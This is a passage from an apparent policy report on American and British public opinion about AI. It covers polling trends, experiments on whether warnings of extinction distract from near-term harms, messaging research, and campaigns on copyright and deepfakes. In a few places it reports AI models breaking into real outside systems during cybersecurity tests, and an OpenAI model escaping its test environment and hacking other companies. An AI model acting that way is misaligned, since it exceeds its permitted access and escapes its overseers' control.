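By this measure AI came last of the 15, partly because people thought nearly everything on the list was likely. A 45% likelihood is still substantial. Cyberattacks, a separate item, came near the top, and hacking is now the AI risk that most Americans rate as high, so some of what people fear from AI today would have counted under a different heading in 2018.

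In April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked a narrower question by having people choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. It surveyed 2,444 adults through Prolific and adjusted the results to match the U.S. population. Nuclear war was the choice of 42%, a pandemic of 8% and AI of 4%. AI ranked last among the five specific causes, which also included climate change and an asteroid impact.

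An estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI. Republicans weren't necessarily more afraid of it, since Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change, which left fewer of them to choose anything else.

When Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society, 72% said only a little or not at all. In a YouGov poll at about the same time, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The two results are compatible because YouGov measured concern about a possibility it had just mentioned, while the question about daily life comes closer to measuring how much AI is on people's minds.

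People who expected AI to do more harm than good overall worried most from day to day. That expectation was more closely linked to daily worry than the belief that AI might cause extinction within 50 years. Rethink Priorities suggests that job losses and similar harms are easier to imagine than extinction, even for people who believe extinction could happen. If so, a resident who fears extinction may be less likely to say so unprompted than one who fears losing her job.

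Embarrassment could also keep people quiet. To test this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18%, but only 9% said they thought so themselves. Some people may have hidden their view for fear of sounding unhinged, or people may have overestimated how worried others were. The results fit either explanation.

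### Pew's record since 2021

Both surveys are old, and neither shows whether people became more worried afterwards. The best record of that comes from Pew, which has asked its question about concern and excitement every year since 2021. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the full series. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

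| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the increase came between two Pew Research Center surveys. Pew conducted the first on December 12–18, 2022, less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the second from July 31 to August 6, 2023. Concern rose by 14 points in those eight months. Many new chatbots, the Hollywood strikes and the one-sentence statement on extinction all came during those months, and Pew's question can't show which of them mattered most. Rethink Priorities polled in the middle of this period, before the extinction statement, so its low figures may have gone out of date within months.

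Since 2023 the national figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, even though AI has become far more capable. One reason may be that the question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

Although the average held steady between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The age differences seen in 2023 have therefore partly reversed. Even if each age group had only 500 people, the simple formula would give a margin of about 6 points on such a change, so neither change is likely to be due to chance.

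Expectations about jobs have worsened more recently. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. That is still far below the 71% who expect fewer jobs overall, which is another reason AI can be a common worry without being many people's biggest one.

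### Trends that come from the wording

The most common mistake in writing about public opinion on AI is to extend trends like these with whatever other polls are available, which can even reverse a trend.

In January 2023, 9% of adults told Monmouth University that AI would do more good than harm. In April, Rethink Priorities found that 48% thought so. The polls asked different questions, so these figures don't show a fivefold rise in optimism. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something frightening. It also found that 46% expected equal amounts of good and harm, compared with 19% in the Rethink Priorities poll, which let people choose from more degrees of each.

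*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys, including a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 in which 34% expected more good from AI and 55% expected more harm. Comparing that poll with Monmouth's would suggest that optimism nearly quadrupled in three years, from 9% to 34%, while comparing it with Rethink Priorities' would suggest that optimism fell by 14 points. The figures are real, but neither comparison shows a trend.

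Similar poll results can also be misleading. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. Labow reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in a late-September AP-NORC poll. Together, the results appear to show no change over seven months.

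The two polls can't show whether opinion changed, because Pew's results include people who were unsure and AP-NORC's answers add up to 99% without any. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives 27% for "about right" and 8% for "too slow" in the AP-NORC poll, which leaves 64% for too fast. In Pew's survey, 63% said "too quickly". Leaving out the people who were unsure raises that share to 75% (63 ÷ 84), and the polls then seem to show an 11-point fall. But 75% isn't the right figure either, because the people who were unsure would not necessarily have divided like everyone else.

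The number of answers people can give also affects poll results. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 42% chose nuclear war, compared with 55% in YouGov's 2025 poll. But YouGov allowed up to three choices, so the higher figure is not evidence that fear of nuclear war grew.

How a pollster recruits people can affect the results as much as the wording of the question. Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Rethink Priorities' respondents came from an opt-in panel, which is another reason not to combine its results with those of Quinnipiac's telephone poll.

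Changes in wording don't always affect people's answers, but researchers have to test to find out. Zhang and Dafoe randomly varied whether people read about "AI", "robots" or both, and found no detectable effect on whether people thought the technology needed careful management. They also found no detectable difference in answers about job losses when the question mentioned 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period.

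Pew's own question also changed slightly after 2021. Roser points out that the 2021 version began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of "artificial intelligence (AI)". Concern was 37% that year and 38% the next, so the change probably made little difference, but it is safer to start the trend in 2022. The large increase came after 2022, so starting there doesn't change the main conclusion.

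### Whether the warnings of 2026 changed opinion

Warnings about AI became much more prominent in the summer and autumn of 2026. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their own models. Leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump pushed back because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage.

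To find out whether these events changed public opinion, one would want the same question asked shortly before and shortly after them. Most of the available polls fail this test:

- Pew's figure of 52% more concerned than excited comes from June 22–28, before the disclosures.
- AP-NORC's 64% comes from after them, but it is a single reading.
- Gallup's increase in workers' fears covers a whole year, and Gallup published it on September 15, too early to catch much of the reaction.
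- Quinnipiac's 55% in March and 73% in September answer different questions, the first about harm in general and the second about human survival.

Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports from Pew's October 12–18 survey of 5,273 adults that more people now worry that AI is moving too fast. One would expect this increase if the calls for a slowdown had an effect.

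Other results from the same survey suggest different causes. The share of adults expecting AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years rose sharply, mostly because of young adults. Neither harm was central to the warnings about hacking and loss of control. Young adults' concern had also been rising since 2024, long before the summer's events. Opinion therefore seems likely to have worsened during 2026, but the warnings were probably only one of several causes.

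In AP-NORC's poll, 31% of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI and 67% disapproved. Many of those who disapproved would presumably say the same about his handling of most issues. But Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she was frustrated specifically by his opposition to regulation.

### AI in the midterms

Even if the warnings made people more worried, they didn't make AI a leading issue in the November 3 elections. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), which Gallup published five days before the vote, lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as voters' top priorities. Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, so a high rating from Democrats on any one issue partly reflects their higher ratings in general.

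AI was more visible in the campaigns than this ranking suggests, because data centers had become prominent in several major races. EconoTimes cites a separate poll in which 72% of people opposed an AI data center in their community. A candidate could therefore talk a lot about AI in one town while voters nationally were thinking mostly about prices.

AI may decide few votes even among people who care about it, because most of them don't see either party as the better choice. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better. Voters worried about prices can blame whoever is in power, but voters who want AI regulated and doubt that either party will do it have little reason to switch.

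Some people also doubt that anyone can do much. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Stewart was more hopeful about regulation and wanted protection for children, teenagers and privacy, but she didn't think Democrats would do better than Trump and said she would stay skeptical until she saw someone act. If a pollster asked what decided her vote, her answer might well show no interest in AI, even though she wants these protections.

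## Testing whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other worries

Legislators have good reason to care about the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from near-term harms. If it is true, a legislator who gives a speech about human extinction makes it slightly harder to interest people in phone scams; otherwise, she can raise both without that tradeoff. Experiments suggest that the hypothesis is mostly wrong about ordinary people's opinions, but it is much less clear whether it is wrong about legislators, who have limited time for hearings.

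### Who has held the hypothesis

Many of the best-known versions of the claim that fear of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms date from the months after the extinction statement of May 2023. *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald 2023) collected more than half a dozen. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained of a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first shifted money and legislative attention away from existing ones. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who wanted people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

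Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who study AI's effects on society, made their case to policymakers in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they listed included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft and the use of artists' work without payment. They urged the public and regulators not to fall for the end-of-humanity hype, which they saw as a maneuver by AI companies.

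People inside AI companies have also held the hypothesis that fear of catastrophe crowds out other worries. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges. Some legislators agree. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, although the committee didn't rule out catastrophe.

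Most of these critics asserted the distraction without explaining how it would work. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to steer debate toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The argument concludes that these effects together leave less effort for today's harms.

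Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings of extinction attract investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it could also be why more people began to worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did attract investment, some of the money could go toward fixing current problems. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can check the argument themselves.

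### The case that the worries reinforce each other

The best argument that fear of catastrophe distracts from other worries is that attention is limited. A newspaper has one front page, and a committee can't hold two hearings in the same room at once. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay that Grunewald quotes, makes this argument about people and institutions, and adds that they take cues from one another about where to direct their attention.

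Grunewald accepts this but points out that the extra attention to extinction could be drawn from subjects unrelated to AI rather than from other AI harms. Worry about one danger from a technology could also increase worry about its other dangers. Someone who reads that an AI model hacked a company may become more suspicious of an odd phone call that seems to be from her grandson.

The two sides predict different results from an experiment in which people read about catastrophe and then rate near-term harms. The ratings should fall if the worries compete, rise if they reinforce each other, and stay the same if they are separate.

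### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran this experiment three times in 2024, with 10,800 people in total:

- Study 1, on February 1, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, on May 21, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, on June 13, had 4,800 Americans.

All participants came from the online panel Prolific, and nobody took part more than once. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender. They also preregistered their hypotheses, publishing them before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose their predictions after seeing the results.

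Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another read five about harms AI causes now, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers wouldn't affect the answers.

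Participants then rated catastrophic risks, near-term harms and benefits on up to three measures. These were capability (how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each one), likelihood (whether it would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did happen). Hoes and Gilardi added the last two measures after Study 1 because they realized the capability question might mix likelihood with impact.

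The table shows how the ratings of people who read the catastrophe headlines differed from those of the control group. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would be likely to pass the usual 0.05 cutoff by chance. They therefore also calculated adjusted p-values, which set a stricter standard.

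| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause near-term harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of near-term harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
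| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of near-term harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was modest, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one step on the five-point scale. Six of the seven effects on near-term harms were also increases, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts, but only one met the stricter standard.

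The exception was in Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of near-term harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the cutoff. A person who has just read about the end of humanity might well find a biased hiring system less serious. But the drop did not appear again in Study 3, which was larger and had each participant rate every harm instead of one chosen at random. The unadjusted p-value in Study 3 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points, so the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. The experiments therefore can't rule out a slight distraction, but a large one looks unlikely.

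Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause near-term harms than catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes people as "much more worried" about present risks. The ratings don't quite support that, because none of the three questions was about how worried people were. Participants also rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

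### From headlines to a legislator's time

Participants spent a few minutes reading five headlines and answered the questions straight afterwards. People follow the news for years, forgetting some stories and hearing others repeated until they seem obvious, so a small effect could grow with repetition or disappear within a day. The experiments also took place two years before AI models broke into real companies' systems, so readers today might respond differently to the same headlines.

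The design also doesn't test an important way distraction could happen. Because the control group read nothing, the catastrophe headlines didn't replace any others. In a real newspaper, an article about extinction might take the place of one about voice-cloning scams, and readers would then know less about scams even if the extinction article didn't change their minds about scams.

Legislators could also be distracted because their time is limited. A senator may care just as much about fraud after a briefing on rogue AI, but if the briefing takes up her only free afternoon, she can't spend that time on fraud. A survey of the public can't measure this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, political agendas and regulators'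 attention an open question.

Grunewald looked for signs that fear of catastrophe was crowding out other worries in 2023 and found few. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and the labeling of AI content. Foundations also kept funding groups that work on current harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years that August, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021.

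The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is evidence that fear of catastrophe does crowd out other worries, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction. The organizers argued that an international meeting should concentrate on global risks and that countries could handle the others at home or through existing international processes. That is reasonable, but it would reassure fraud victims only if their own governments then acted on fraud.

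Copyright, which matters to artists, may be another exception. Grunewald used a statistical model to estimate how Google searches about extinction from AI affected searches on other subjects. Most effects were close to zero, but an unusually large rise in searches about extinction went with a moderate fall in searches about copyright. Interest in copyright still grew overall that year. Grunewald calls the model weak evidence because other events could have affected both kinds of search. He also discloses that he works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about catastrophe.

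Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, once argued that extinction talk was a distraction but has since said he was wrong. He doesn't think it has distracted policymakers either, because campaigners on safety and on ethics have benefited from each other's work even when unwilling to cooperate. Some people who fear extinction worry instead that efforts to fix today's products will draw talent and money away from controlling more powerful systems. Testing how catastrophe headlines affect near-term worries can't show whether they are right.

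### An hour of argument at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how an audience's views changed after a longer discussion of extinction. At Harvard on March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and then took questions.

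About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after. Both surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely without interference. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

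Newcomers changed their minds most after an hour of discussion, and they tended to become more worried. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Confidence also rose most among newcomers, who had started out unsure.

This audience was unusual even before Soares spoke. At the start, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024, as did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. People who attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title are probably easier to convince than most. The survey also had no comparison group, and although it was anonymous, people may have given higher answers to please a speaker they had just heard.

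The speaker was also one of the two researchers, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the survey. The questions didn't mention jobs, scams or any other near-term harm, so the results can't show whether an hour of talk about extinction makes people care less about those harms. Repeating the event with three extra questions would be an easy way to find out.

### The messages people found most compelling

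Even if worry about catastrophe doesn't crowd out other worries, appealing to it may be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* with 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

The researchers compared the messages using maximum difference scaling. Each participant saw four messages at a time and had to pick the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times on average. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

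Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about extinction had the lowest average score. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six.

These scores are relative, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people want to call their legislator. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to describe extinction. A single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, and one clumsy sentence about extinction could have had the same effect on its theme. Participants chose which messages they found compelling, but they didn't have to sign or send anything.

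People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. So although jobs was the theme that won the message test, it may not prompt many letters to legislators.

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their children might have a romantic relationship with an AI. Respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

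Two newer surveys suggest that the results depend on the place and the question. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank, found that Swedes were more negative about AI's effects than people in the five countries Seismic surveyed, and most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment. GZERO Media (2026) reports on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including those five. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration. This suggests that AI doesn't always rank low, although asking about the future may have favored it.

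The Seismic Foundation is a campaign group rather than a neutral pollster. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for its five-country survey, describes the group's mission as making responsible AI "a human priority". Trippenbach and colleagues, who work at the foundation, write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see messages about extinction fail. But the foundation was already presenting AI as a personal and family issue three months before the message test, and the result supported that strategy.

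### Why extinction might persuade fewer people

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death and react defensively to them. They underestimate exponential growth, so they don't expect AI to improve as quickly as it might. And they pay more attention to information that relates to their own lives, which is a hard connection to make with an AI takeover. The team says it inferred all three from research on other subjects and hasn't tested them on AI.

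In the autumn 2026 polls, about three-quarters of adults expressed concern about human survival and a third saw a high risk of extinction. These results make it hard to believe the strongest version of the argument, that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. A weaker version is still plausible, because answering a pollster's question takes far less effort than joining a campaign. People could acknowledge the danger when asked and then put it out of their minds.

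The message test is evidence against a narrow version of the personal relevance explanation, in which people respond only to threats to themselves. Older people, especially those over 65 with adult children, responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, even though many of them are retired. They were probably thinking of their families. If people will act to protect a grandchild's career, they might also act to protect the grandchild's life if they believe the danger is real.

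Disbelief may be a bigger obstacle than fear of death. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, whose members turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to messages. The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence of catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

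For the second round, the consultants replaced the executives with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had seemed like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible. If fear of death had been the main obstacle, a more realistic threat should have made people more defensive.

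This is still weak evidence, because Engagious doesn't give the number of participants and made other changes between rounds, such as admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction. But the evidence does suggest that the 2025 message test may already be out of date, since nobody could have mentioned this incident in October 2025.

### Whether to lead with extinction

Campaigners who want strict rules for advanced AI disagree about how to win public support. Some tell people directly that AI could kill everyone. Others start with jobs, children or power bills and hope to build support for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk.

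Those who prefer to focus on familiar harms have stronger experimental evidence. Besides the Seismic test, they can cite an experiment by Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest movements. The group's Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a plan to measure both stated intentions and actions such as signing a petition. In March 2026 the group had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14, the lowest of all. These scores are not percentages of people. Job loss did much worse than in the American test, so campaigners can't assume that the most common worry will bring the most action.

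This side also has an argument about policy. After several teenagers died by suicide following conversations with chatbots, parents wanted protection for their children. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that the remedies could include safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce catastrophic risk. In the first Engagious round, people supported six policies, including mandatory incident reporting and an emergency shutdown switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that a campaigner could win support for these rules without mentioning extinction.

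The other side replies that campaigns about familiar harms tend to win familiar remedies. A parent who is angry about chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit, which wouldn't stop a company from building a system it can't control. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A member of Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that campaigns against specific AI harms had stayed scattered and local and had not grown into a movement about the larger danger.

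Supporters of a direct approach can also point to people who have responded to it. At Harvard, the newcomers moved most, and the campaign group ControlAI has successfully used the word "extinction" with legislators. Protests in London offer a rough comparison. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that about 1,000 people joined a rally on November 21 by PauseAI, which campaigns mainly on extinction and wants a moratorium on advanced systems. Two weeks later, hundreds joined a march whose organizers listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage as concerns in Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI*. The larger turnout for PauseAI is some evidence that fear of extinction can bring people onto the streets, but turnout also depends on publicity and organization, and both crowds were tiny for a city of nine million.

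Engagious recommends combining the two approaches. Its script starts with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then covers the Hugging Face incident and catastrophe, in that order, and ends with a call for specific rules. Conservatives in the focus groups reluctantly accepted government regulation after hearing the script, although they preferred particular measures to "more regulation" in general. The results from Hoes and Gilardi suggest this approach is fairly safe for people who care mainly about near-term harms, since adding catastrophe to the message probably won't make the public care much less about those harms.

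It does make constituent mail harder to interpret. If a campaign turns that script into a form letter, the letter will mention jobs first even if the organizers care most about extinction, and a resident who sends it may care about only one of the harms it lists. Staff can treat the order of worries in a letter as the sender's own only if the sender wrote the letter.

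## Who contacts legislators about AI art, scams and jobs

The groups most worried about AI differ greatly in how well organized they are. Actors and musicians have unions, famous allies and a specific bill to support. Most fraud victims discover their loss alone. A truck driver and a paralegal who both fear losing work to AI may never meet, and may not want the same law.

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of such differences in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a small group with a lot at stake each gain enough from a campaign to justify the effort, while members of a large group tend to leave the work to others. This suggests that a small, organized group with a specific demand about AI will send legislators more mail than a large, scattered one. The evidence on creative workers fits this hypothesis fairly well. Scams and jobs are harder to judge because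 the available figures measure losses and worry, not messages to legislators.

### Britain's consultation on copyright

The best-documented campaign is from the UK, where the government asked the public from December 17, 2024, to February 25, 2025, whether AI developers should need permission to train their systems on copyrighted work. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online form and 1,410 by email. The government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the online respondents' preferences.

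| Option | Share of online respondents |
|---|---|
| Require a license in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Let developers use works unless the owner opts out | 3% |
| Let developers use works, with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

Ministers had said they preferred the exception with an opt-out, but only about 300 online respondents agreed. Nichol, reporting for the British broadcaster LBC, puts the opposition at 95%, counting both people who wanted a stricter law and people who wanted no change.

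The 88% is a share of respondents, not of the British public. Most responses came from copyright owners and the creative industries. Most respondents from technology companies favored one of the two exceptions, but there were far fewer of them. People outside these industries with only a mild opinion about artists' pay had little reason to fill in a form with more than 40 questions.

Interested organizations also distributed template letters and ready-made survey answers, and over 3,000 responses used them. The government calls this just under a third of the total, but 3,000 would be closer to a quarter, so the true number is probably between 3,000 and 3,800. If it was 3,800, and all of these responses came through the online form and asked for compulsory licenses, then about 5,100 of the other 6,300 online respondents, or 81%, also wanted licenses in all cases. The templates therefore increased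 the number of responses much more than they changed the result. But campaigns also persuade people to write in their own words, so the other responses weren't necessarily spontaneous.

Elton John and Dua Lipa helped lead the opposition. *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), by the international law firm Squire Patton Boggs, calls the number of responses unusually high and treats the result as a success for the campaign. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain said creators had spoken "with one voice", according to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License* (2025).

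Performers and the organizations that represent them commercially were less united about digital replicas, which are AI copies of a person's voice or face. Some performers wanted a right to control their replicas that they could never sign away. The organizations often wanted performers to be able to transfer that right, presumably so that a record label or agency could manage it.

The government promised that humans would read every response without using AI, and about 80 officials reviewed them, an average of about 144 each. Few legislators' offices could match that workload. The officials recorded the themes in each answer and whether it was positive or negative, so they could see, for example, that people who wanted licenses often also wanted developers to disclose their training data.

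#### What the government did

In March 2026 the government dropped its preferred option and said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that reform would help both the economy and the public. It promised to gather more evidence. The campaigners had stopped the option they feared, but they did not get the reform they wanted. For now the law stays as it is, which was the first choice of only 7% of online respondents.

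The existing law is much closer to the campaigners' position than an opt-out would have been, because developers who copy protected works in Britain generally need permission unless an exception applies. But large AI companies told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States, where British copyright law doesn't apply. So even a strict new licensing law might have done little for a British illustrator whose pictures a company had copied overseas.

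The government retreated partly because of the volume of responses, but it also cited gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws. Some AI developers and researchers disliked the opt-out too, because they considered it stricter than the rules abroad.

Agreement among respondents seems to have affected the government's response on two narrower questions. Most people who answered the question about works created entirely by AI wanted to end copyright protection for those works, and the government proposed to do so. Respondents disagreed on how to protect people's voices and faces, and the government promised only to explore options. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, reported that ministers planned a separate consultation on digital replicas for the summer of 2026.

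The consultation is imperfect evidence about constituent contact, since the responses went to government officials instead of members of Parliament. Legislators became involved through a data bill, as the two houses sent copyright amendments back and forth until they agreed on a compromise that required the government to publish its report and an economic assessment, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*. Ministers also met members of the House of Commons in October 2025 and members of the House of Lords in November. More than 50 specialists from the creative industries, research and technology joined working groups, so the best-connected people on both sides had a more direct channel than the consultation form.

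### Comments to the US Copyright Office

American creative workers had a similar chance to comment in August 2023, when the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, asked for views on AI. It received more than 10,000 comments by December. Britain's consultation drew more than five times as many responses per person.

One possible reason is that the British government had announced a plan that creative workers disliked, while the Copyright Office asked open questions without proposing a law. A template rejecting "option 3" is easier to write than one answering a long list of legal questions. But the two exercises also differed in timing and publicity, and neither was limited to residents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

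American artists can also sue. The defendants usually argue that training AI on copyrighted work is "fair use", which allows some copying without permission. The Copyright Office referred to dozens of such lawsuits in a May 2025 report on AI training, and the UK government put the number of American copyright cases at more than 70 in a 2026 report. A few dozen plaintiffs can start a lawsuit that affects millions of works without writing to Congress, so a legislator who receives no mail about AI training can't conclude that local artists accept it.

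### The performers' campaign for the NO FAKES Act

The largest American campaign by performers is about copies of people rather than of their work. The NO FAKES Act, sponsored by both Democrats and Republicans, would give Americans a federal right over their own voices and likenesses. Platforms would have to remove AI deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) traces the bill from a 2023 draft through introductions in 2024 and 2025 to a revised version on May 20, 2026.

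Supporters of the NO FAKES Act contact Congress through several channels at once. SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers, published an open letter asking Congress to pass the bill. Two days before a Senate committee voted, Fuster (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* that the letter had 16,000 signatures. The union's *Support the NO FAKES Act* page also offers a form message to members of Congress, with a blank for the sender's name.

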